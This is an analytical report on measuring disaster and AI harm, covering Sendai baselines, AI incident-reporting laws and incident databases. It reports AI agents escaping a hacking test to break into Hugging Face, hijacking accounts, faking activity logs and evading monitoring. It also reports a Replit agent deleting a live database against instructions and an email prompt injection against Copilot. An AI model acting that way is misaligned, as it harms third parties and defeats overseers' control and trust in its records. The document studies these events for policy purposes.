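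The same notes define a disaster death as one that occurs during or directly after the disaster, as a direct result of it. Most of Hurricane Maria's estimated 2,975 excess deaths would probably not qualify. A government that reported excess mortality would look far worse than one that followed the definition.

### One extreme year

Deaths from disasters vary so much from year to year that even a ten-year average can mislead. Take an invented country, again with 20 million people. Disasters kill 100 people in each of nine years and 2,100 in the tenth, when there is a major earthquake. That makes 3,000 deaths in the decade, or 300 a year:

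300 ÷ 20,000,000 × 100,000 = 1.5 deaths per 100,000 a year

Without the earthquake year, the average is 100 deaths a year and the rate is 0.5.

In the next decade no major earthquake strikes, but more people settle on flood plains and disasters kill 120 people every year. If the population stays the same, the rate is 0.6.

| Baseline | Baseline rate | Rate in the next decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
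| All ten years | 1.5 | 0.6 | 60% fall |
| Without the extreme year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% rise |

The government could truthfully announce that it had cut the death rate by 60%, even though every ordinary year was worse than before. Bad luck can also hide an improvement. Suppose the baseline decade had no earthquake, and better flood defences then cut deaths to 80 a year in nine years of the next decade. If an earthquake raised the toll to 2,100 in the remaining year, the decade's rate would be 1.41, almost three times the baseline.

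If an earthquake of this size strikes once every 50 years on average, the chance of a decade without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. A country whose baseline includes such an earthquake will therefore probably show large progress whatever its government does.

Dropping the extreme year is not a good solution either. It removes 70% of the deaths in the example, and a government that had strengthened its schools against earthquakes would get no credit. UNISDR recommends that countries report losses by event, so that analysts can calculate trends with and without catastrophes. In the example, publishing both rates would have exposed the problem immediately.

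The global baseline, 2005 to 2014, also includes extreme years. Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008 and the Haiti earthquake of 2010 each killed more than 100,000 people by most estimates. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) puts disaster deaths over the baseline period at 88,185 a year, or about 882,000 in total. If that total includes both disasters in full, they account for more than a fifth of it.

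### The results so far

By October 2025, 176 countries had reported on the global targets through the UN's online system, according to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*. Only 87 had reported on all seven, and 84 had broken down their data by sex, age and disability. The main results, which exclude Covid-19, point in opposite directions:

| Yearly average per 100,000 people | 2005–2014 | 2016–2025 | Change |
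|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and missing people | 2.12 | 0.75 | 65% fall |
| Affected people | 1,227 | 2,449 | 100% rise |

The number of countries with a national disaster strategy rose from 56 in 2015 to 151 in 2026. The number with early warning systems for several hazards rose from 55 to 128, although 62 countries rated the effectiveness of their own systems as limited to moderate.

UNDRR's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025), a summary of the Secretary-General's yearly report, lists "halving disaster mortality" among the advances. Deaths probably did fall, since the average yearly number of deaths in the Statistics Division's figures dropped by 53% and warnings reached more countries, but the size of the fall is less certain.

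These periods differ from the ones governments agreed to compare. The years 2016 to 2019 belong to neither the baseline nor the target period, and nobody can make the agreed comparison until the data for 2030 are in. An interim figure is still useful, but a catastrophe before then could change it a lot.

Excluding Covid-19 affects the result far more than the choice of years does. The Sendai Framework covers biological hazards, and governments have reported about seven million Covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, or 700,000 a year over a decade. Including them would turn the 65% fall into a several-fold rise. There is a good case for excluding them, because the pandemic would hide any benefit from better flood warnings, but the claim that "disaster mortality has halved" is true only if Covid-19 is left out.

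The averages also cover different groups of countries. In the Statistics Division's figures, 88,185 deaths a year at a rate of 2.11 per 100,000 people imply a population of about 4.2 billion. For 2015 to 2024, 41,023 deaths a year at a rate of 0.75 imply about 5.5 billion. That is an increase of 31%, but the world's population grew by only about 12% between the midpoints of the two periods, so the later average must include more countries. By March 2024, the UN had received first reports from Lesotho, Sierra Leone and Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people.

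If the new countries have fewer deaths per person than the rest, adding them lowers the global rate even if no one has become safer. If they have more, the real improvement is larger than the published one. UNDRR could address this by also publishing the rate for only the countries that have data for both periods.

### When better records look like worse disasters

The doubling of the affected rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose disasters affect 400,000 people a year in some country, but officials record only 100,000 of them. Ten years later the true number has fallen to 200,000 and officials record everyone. The reported figure has doubled even though the real one has halved. A government that improves its records can therefore appear to be doing worse than one that neglects them.

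This is probably a bigger problem for counts of affected people than for counts of deaths. Many countries register deaths anyway, but damaged roofs and lost harvests go unrecorded unless somebody sets out to count them. The UN Statistics Division attributes the rise in affected people to urbanisation, environmental damage and climate change. All three are plausible causes, but its account leaves out better recording.

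The baseline may well be unreliable. In September 2015, six months after governments had chosen 2005 to 2015 as the comparison period, Maskrey counted only 85 countries with comparable national loss databases. Another 32 expected to develop one in 2015 or 2016. Countries were supposed to establish their baselines afterwards, so many had to reconstruct past losses from surviving files and newspapers.

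The baseline figures are still changing. In 2026 publications, the Statistics Division gives 1,199 affected people per 100,000 for 2005 to 2014, while UNDRR gives 1,227. This 2% difference is small compared with a doubling, but it would matter to a country trying to show a 5% improvement.

Each government also decides what counts as critical infrastructure or a basic service, and describes its choice in notes to the data. One might include every village footbridge and another only motorway bridges. A country's own trend can still be sound as long as it keeps to its definitions, but a global total combines counts based on different definitions.

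The published totals for infrastructure are confusing. UNDRR gives 92,947 damaged or destroyed facilities worldwide for the whole of 2016 to 2025, but 37,493 a year for the least developed countries alone, which over ten years would be about four times the world total. The 92,947 may be a yearly average.

The target for economic losses refers to global GDP, but the reported figures appear to leave out much of the world economy. UNDRR puts direct losses for 2016 to 2025 at more than $1 trillion, or over 0.3% of the reporting countries' combined GDP. That is about $100 billion a year, which implies a combined GDP of about $33 trillion, little more than a third of the world economy.

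### The UN statistical framework

In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission, the UN's highest body for statistics, endorsed a common standard that could reduce these inconsistencies. The Inter-Agency Expert Group on Disaster-related Statistics' *The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* (2026) has six chapters:

1. The need for a framework, and its relation to other international agreements.
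2. Concepts, definitions and classifications, including the UN hazard codes.
3. The institutions that produce disaster data and how they should work together.
4. Exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity.
5. The occurrence of hazardous events and their impacts.
6. Spending on disaster risk reduction.

The fourth chapter goes furthest beyond a traditional loss database, because its statistics don't depend on a disaster happening. Coping capacity is the ability of people and organisations to manage a disaster with their skills and resources. Even in a year without floods, a town can count its rescue boats, its trained volunteers, and the people and houses on its flood plain. The expert group illustrates such measurements with flood exposure in Pontianak and a study of preparedness in Padang, both in Indonesia.

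UNDRR's *Global Framework for Disaster-Related Statistics* calls these "non-event statistics". In the invented country above, they would show whether flood deaths had risen faster or more slowly than the number of people on the flood plain. The Sendai death rate can't show this, because its denominator is the whole population, including people who don't live on the flood plain.

The chapter on impacts covers people, assets such as houses and forests, and flows such as lost production and interrupted services. Compilers enter the losses from a three-year drought separately for each year. UNDRR's *FAQs on the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* explains that long, cumulative processes without clear event boundaries count as underlying risk factors, not disaster losses. This rule keeps the accounts simple, but applying it to AI would exclude emotional dependence on chatbots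 and the gradual loss of trust in information.

The spending accounts use actual transactions rather than planned budgets, and cover those whose main purpose is disaster risk reduction. A finance ministry could use them to compare what it spent on flood defences with the losses in later floods.

National statistical offices coordinate the work, set common methods and check quality. Disaster management offices supply operational data on hazards, impacts and the response, and health, environment and infrastructure agencies add their own records. A disaster office has an interest in showing that its programmes work, so it also helps to have a statistician from another institution check the figures.

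The framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary. In its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026), the Statistical Commission "encouraged countries to implement the Framework" and called on the expert group to develop guidance, tools and training. The framework adds no indicators or reporting duties, and each country can choose which parts to adopt and when. Katsanakis (2026) states in *Advancing Disaster-Related Statistics* that a global consultation drew 78 responses and identified no clear gaps. That is encouraging, although Katsanakis works for UNDRR, which helped to write the framework, and broad support is easier to get for a voluntary text.

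### Eleven years from targets to standard

The main dates show how slowly agreement came:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Governments agree the Sendai targets |
| September 2015 | A working group of government experts first meets to choose indicators |
| February 2017 | The General Assembly endorses the 38 indicators and a recommendation to develop statistical standards |
| March 2018 | Countries can begin reporting through the Sendai Framework Monitor |
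| 2018 | The Statistical Commission welcomes more attention to disaster statistics |
| 2019 | The Commission asks UN bodies to work on a common framework |
| 2020 | The new expert group receives its terms of reference |
| 2021 and 2023 | The group sends progress reports to the Commission |
| March 2026 | The Commission endorses the framework |

The framework builds on one that Asian and Pacific countries endorsed in 2018, according to a senior UN official quoted in Scoop's *UN Endorses First-Ever Global Statistical Framework To Measure Disaster Risk And Impacts*. Even with that earlier work, the global standard came 11 years after the targets and less than five years before they expire.

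Countries were right to start reporting in 2018 under rougher rules rather than wait for the statistical standard. If they had waited, there would be almost no Sendai data today. People who want comparable statistics on AI harm have even less reason to wait, because few of today's AI products will still be in use in 11 years. They could start with a few provisional definitions and improve them as cases come in.

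### A baseline for AI harm

A baseline period works best when the thing exposed to harm changes slowly. The world's population grew by about an eighth between the two Sendai comparison periods, but in the estimate for chatbots and self-harm, weekly US chatbot users grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025.

An invented AI service that grows at this speed shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose for now that every harmful event is on record:

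| Year | Uses (millions) | Harmful events | Events per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 2,400 | 8 |
| 3 | 700 | 4,200 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

Harm in year 4 is five times the year 1 level and 19% above the year 3 level, but harm per use is half the year 1 level. A campaigner, a minister and the company could each accurately cite a different one of these figures.

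A fixed baseline period, as in the Sendai targets, keeps growth in total harm visible and prevents a government from quietly choosing an easier comparison later. But an early year of AI use may have little in common with the present, because a product's first users are often unlike later ones and some harms did not exist yet. If a database has no cases of a harm in the baseline year, a percentage change cannot be calculated, and if it has only two, one more case is a 50% increase. A longer baseline would smooth out these small numbers, but over ten years the products themselves would change too much for a useful comparison.

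**A rolling period**, such as the previous year or the previous three years, compares products that are more alike, but it makes steady growth look modest. Harm that grows by 20% every year is about six times as high after ten years, yet a report comparing each year with the one before would never show more than a 20% rise. An extreme event also shifts a rolling average twice, once when it enters the window and again when it leaves. In the invented country with the earthquake, the ten-year average would fall from 300 deaths to 100 once the earthquake year dropped out, even if nothing else had changed.

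**A rate per use** is the best measure of whether a product is becoming safer, but it requires a sensible unit. A message, an hour of conversation and a day's work by an AI agent are not equivalent. New, harmless uses also lower the rate. If the service added a billion spelling corrections in year 4, events per million uses would drop from 5 to 2.5 without any reduction in harm. Companies also hold most of the usage data and have an interest in the result. Statistical offices could reduce reliance on company data by asking about AI use in household surveys, much as the new UN framework has them measure exposure between disasters.

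A rate per use is also a poor measure when the victims are not the users. The girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them had never opened the app. For such harms, the Sendai denominator, population, is better. Calculating the number of victims per 100,000 residents requires only a count of victims and a census, and no company can change the population figure. This rate measures the burden on society, not the safety of a product, so it would rise in the example above while the rate per use fell.

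**A reconstructed past** is built by applying today's definitions to old complaints, court files, hospital notes and news archives. Suppose people recorded only 400 of the 1,000 harmful events in year 1, but all 5,000 in year 4. Recorded harm then rises 12.5-fold. If researchers later find another 300 events from year 1, the increase shrinks to about sevenfold, still above the true fivefold rise. The remaining 300 are probably beyond recovery, because companies have deleted the chat logs or nobody at the time asked whether AI was involved. Researchers can also reconstruct harms that leave documents more fully, so fraud would have a better baseline than psychological harm.

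A fixed baseline seems the best choice for measuring the total burden of AI harm, as long as governments start recording harms before they choose the baseline period. A country that began collecting data in 2027 could treat that year as a trial, fix its definitions, and use 2028 and 2029 as the baseline. It could compare later years with that baseline using victims per 100,000 residents, and add a rate per use for products with reliable usage data, such as self-driving cars. However, nobody could say much about the trend before 2030, and the years in which AI use grew fastest would have no reliable baseline.

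## The Hugging Face breach: what reporting laws capture

A country that starts recording AI harms in 2027 can use company reports as well as newspapers, because several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. How much these laws add to the record depends on their wording. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU, but officials in its home state of California said the event did not qualify for a report there.

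Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the breach during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. They had also used accounts on four other online services. In their accounts of the breach, neither company mentions any deaths or injuries or estimates the cost of the damage.

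### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring and welfare. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, known as "frontier" models.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
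|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest disruption | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
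| **Who receives it** | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **What the public sees** | No required publication | No required publication | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |
| **Start** | Postponed to December 2027 or later | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

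Only California's duty and the EU's duty for general-purpose models applied at the time of the break-in. EU lawmakers have moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's page on high-risk systems gives the earlier date of August 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for developers.

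Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could find incidents that a developer overlooked or withheld. Without audits, a regulator depends on each developer to recognise and report its own failures.

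Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and disclosed it first, had no duty to report under any of these AI laws. Reporting under these laws starts with the company whose product caused the harm, whereas disaster records usually start with the district that suffered the loss.

### One break-in, two answers

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
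- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt.

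OpenAI's agents had escaped its control but had injured nobody. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". The legislature had deliberately narrowed the law. A California Assembly committee's list of changes to the bill includes limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

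It is less clear whether the incident was reportable as deception. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research group METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exemption for deception tests might not apply. The developer is the first to judge whether the faked logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

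Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible remedies. An incident need not injure anyone to qualify. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. OpenAI has signed the code, which is probably why it treated the break-in as reportable.

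Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably didn't, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to models already on it. But the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was available in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research prototype had been the only model involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the break-in, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm.

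According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear what happens when a model leaves a closed test and reaches real systems.

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An official report can therefore start an inquiry, but it may give statisticians little more detail than a press release would.

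### Harms below every threshold

These triggers work like EM-DAT's entry criteria, and several AI harms described earlier would not meet any of them. The table assumes each event happened where the laws are in force. Apart from the first row, the answers are readings of the legal text, not decisions by officials.

| Event | California | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
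| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to officials | Reported | No |
| False note about drug use in a patient's record | No | No | Probably not |
| Father loses $9,000 to a cloned voice | No | No | No |
| Pupils make fake nude images of classmates | No | Probably not | No |
| Teenager dies after months of chatbot conversations | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| Algorithm wrongly accuses families of benefit fraud | No | No | Yes, if it breaches laws protecting their rights |

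The benefit case qualifies because the EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's definition has no equivalent. It also lacks a criterion based on the number of people affected, like the one EM-DAT uses to include disasters that kill nobody. A model could expose the private conversations of a million people without requiring a report in California, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion.

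Like small floods in Colombia, AI-related fraud can cause large total losses even when every case is below the reporting threshold. In the FBI's 2025 figures, the 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $632 million, an average of about $144,000 each. At that rate, losses would pass $6 billion in ten years without a single case coming near California's threshold.

The laws also have different rules for attributing harm. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link to the harm or thinks one is reasonably likely, and its first report can be incomplete. It is much easier to show that a link is reasonably likely than to show that a death would not have happened without the system. If the same standard applied to chatbots, a company might have to report a suicide years before a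 court decided what had caused it. Statisticians would have to label such reports as suspected cases.

### Near misses before the breach

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Several less serious events preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, and it is hard to say which of them were near misses and which did some harm.

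In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also targeted the software registry RubyGems that month. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. In another case, agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

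Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent the AI Office a formal report on the Hugging Face incident but not on those involving RubyGems or the German website. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, and OpenAI appears to have read the duty narrowly. A company that reported all three would have a worse-looking record than OpenAI for the same behaviour.

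A report on the events of May could also have given Hugging Face several weeks' warning. OpenAI acknowledges that it detected irregular activity that month, but Küsters writes that its monitoring system missed the agents' coordination, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. No reporting law would have captured the coordination before then, because OpenAI could not report what it had not recognised.

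Even when everyone knows about an event, they can count it in several ways:

| Unit | Count for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Break-ins at a company | 1 |
| Online services involved | 5, including the four where agents used accounts |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Actions in the attacker's log | More than 17,000 |
| AIM entries | At least 4 |

A law that covers near misses would have to define what counts as one near miss. Otherwise, one developer could report 700 misbehaving agents where another would report a single test that went wrong, and a regulator could not compare the two reports.

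AIM shows how a press-based tracker can spread one event across several entries. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, before OpenAI had come forward. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) appeared a week after that. In August, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covered the company's two-week pause in development. According to the AI-written summary from late July, the models breached four other platforms, whereas OpenAI described the misuse of one account on each.

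### Do company filings fill the gap?

American securities law is another possible source of data. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about their material risks and may be liable for misleading them. In 2025, 72% of companies in the S&P 500 share index named AI as a material risk in their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023, according to *Whose Risks Count?*.

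The study tests whether these warnings match the harm that AI causes. Its researchers merged records from AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in them. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event:

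| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only in the next filing | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The 44.5% figure is generous because it counts a company's warning about a kind of harm as a match even if the company never mentions the event. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's owner, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. It had given no such warning about changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

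The share with no disclosure depends partly on the risk categories. It falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad types of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. The coding looks reliable, since the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents (kappa = 0.92).

Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Chincholikar and Chawla, cited in the study, had also found that companies rarely mention specific incidents in later filings.

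Filings leave these gaps because materiality is an entry threshold that depends more on the company than on the victim. A $5 million settlement could matter a great deal to investors in a small software firm and hardly at all to investors in Alphabet, even if the victims had lost the same amount. The filings also describe risks but seldom give the number of events, so nobody could calculate a yearly total from them.

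More specific rules might help. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose specific information about their safety records in financial filings. A general warning about AI, by contrast, can stay the same no matter how many people a company's product harms.

### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Two of these would extend reporting laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, these two changes would probably have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California and removed the doubt about the EU's testing exemption.

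Kara would also require developers to preserve specified data and make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them. Hugging Face went five days without publicly identifying its attacker, a delay that traceable agents might have prevented. Independent investigators would examine what went wrong in sufficiently serious events. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to 18 days of activity and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards.

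The remaining proposals are to trial legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan repairs, with checks that they make the repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

These measures would help engineers prevent a repeat, but most would be less useful for statistics. None of the seven covers exposure, so a regulator still could not tell whether reports rose because agents became less safe or because people used them more. Developers could supply the number of agent tasks with their reports.

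### The case for narrow thresholds

The most obvious drawback of broader reporting is the work of reading the reports. If a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a month and one in 10,000 includes an unauthorised action, the company would have to send the regulator 1,000 reports a month, most of them trivial. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

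Confidentiality also matters, because OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and an early public report could have helped criminals use it before the company fixed it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses getting usable information to the right people in time. That aim is sound for an emergency, but a system built only for it would leave the public with no record of how often emergencies occur.

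The third cost is legal. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies that break the EU's reporting rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that users may also sue. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a report could still help a claimant, as McGregor's argument about liability suggests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Legislators would have to draft that protection carefully, because if it covered the underlying facts as well as the report, a company could weaken a victim's case by reporting the harm first.

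All three objections are stronger against detailed reports on every near miss than against a simple count. A company could send full accounts of serious events within days. Every three months, it could also send a table showing the number of lesser events, sorted by type, and the number of tasks its agents had carried out. Officials could read the table in minutes. It would not reveal an unrepaired flaw and would give a claimant little to use in court. Since the break-in, OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and adding these counts would be a modest first step.

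## The OECD reporting framework and other designs for a common record

A regulator could add up companies' counts of minor incidents only if they all counted the same thing. Several groups have designed standard incident records to make this possible. The OECD's design is the most influential, because two standards bodies have built on it.

### From incident to disaster

The OECD's framework uses Perset and Aranda's definitions, which distinguish three levels of actual harm. The lowest is the *AI incident*, in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. A *serious AI incident* involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI disaster* is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its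 capacity to cope using its own resources.

Death is the only clear threshold here. "Serious" harm to property has no minimum amount, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious. Whether an event is a disaster depends on where it happens, since a week without power could overwhelm a small island but not a large country. That is reasonable when deciding who needs outside help, but it makes counts of disasters hard to compare. Analysts would do better to filter events by deaths or money lost.

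Perset and Aranda also include a "series of events" in their definitions so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. But the definitions don't specify when a series ends or whether its parts still count separately. If 1,000 small frauds together make one serious incident, a database could record one event, 1,000 or 1,001.

### The 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four sources: AIID, AIM, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and the OECD's portal of product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

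| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Quantification of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | – | People affected; effects on human rights; AI principles involved |
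| Economic context | – | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | – | Role of the training data |
| AI model | – | Role of the model; usage rights; interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | – | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | – | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

A report can therefore be complete without a date or a country. The description will often mention both, but an analyst would have to extract them from free text before counting incidents by year or place. A short mandatory section does make reporting easier for victims, some of whom won't know when the harm began. An "unknown" option would allow for this while still requiring a date from everyone else.

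The field for quantifying harm is a list of tick boxes for economic losses, death, injury, number of affected stakeholders, compensation and "other". It has no defined place for a number, a currency or a range, so someone reporting an accident could tick the same box for two deaths as for 200.

Countries may adapt the form, for example by making more fields mandatory, and they decide for themselves how to respond to reports. This flexibility makes the framework easier to adopt. But if one country requires dates and another requires harm figures, their records may reliably share only the seven fields that were mandatory in the original form.

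### Three other designs

In *AI Incidents*, written for Georgetown's CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a list of components for mandatory reporting in the United States. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, by Agarwal and Nene (2025) of Indian government institutes, sets out a record with 30 fields and categories for failures in systems such as telecoms and power networks. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a database of 487 records about AI agents.

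All four designs separate causes from harms, but they do less well on the other questions that disaster researchers would ask:

| Question | OECD | CSET | Agarwal and Nene | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fix what one record is? | No | No | No, but each has an ID | Yes, though records vary in scale |
| Does it hold loss amounts with units and ranges? | No | No | No | No usable amounts |
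| Does it separate cause from harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state an attribution rule? | Types of link, but no test | Contributing factors, but no test | No | Rules for who acted, but no "but for" test |
| Does it link related events? | No | No | No | It merges duplicates |
| Does it record exposure? | Only breadth of deployment | Unclear | No | No |
| Does it preserve revisions? | No | No | No | Partly |

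Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. Several reports of one event share a record. An attack that exploits a known weakness gets a new record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm. Each record has a permanent number that the team will never reassign. The rules are clear, but they count a malware campaign with thousands of victims as one record, the same as a single company's lost database.

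The registry also separates realised harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Only the Replit case counts as realised harm. Overall, 38% of records involve realised harm, but this share depends heavily on the source. Of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations, only five involve realised harm.

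People may disagree about what belongs in a database even when they agree on a definition. Agarwal and Nene, citing an earlier OECD paper, doubted that the OECD's definition would cover a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright in training their models. Perset and Aranda's later paper gives copyright infringement during training as an example of harm that can occur before a system is widely deployed. A common framework needs a published list of borderline cases as well as a definition.

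Agarwal and Nene record losses in separate fields for eight kinds of harm, so a coder could describe the injuries and the lost revenue from a power cut separately. But the fields hold descriptions rather than amounts, and the severity scale depends on geography. Nationwide outages are "critical" and regional ones "moderate", so a blackout across Luxembourg would rank above one in an Indian state with 200 million people.

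Kumar and colleagues included bands for financial loss, but too few of their sources contained enough information to assign one. Adding a field to a reporting form is of little use unless someone who knows the answer is required to fill it in.

The OECD form offers six types of link between an AI system and an incident. Three are direct: the system was the main cause, contributed to the incident or failed to act. The others are human error, breach of the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last category covers both a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis and someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. A statistician would need to separate these cases, because better training might reduce overreliance but not intentional misuse.

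Kumar and colleagues instead record who acted. In 380 records the AI agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on an AI system's output. They marked 113 records as debatable. Of the cases in which an agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, but relabelling the debatable records could change that figure to anywhere from 27% to 42%. Other databases could easily publish a range like this.

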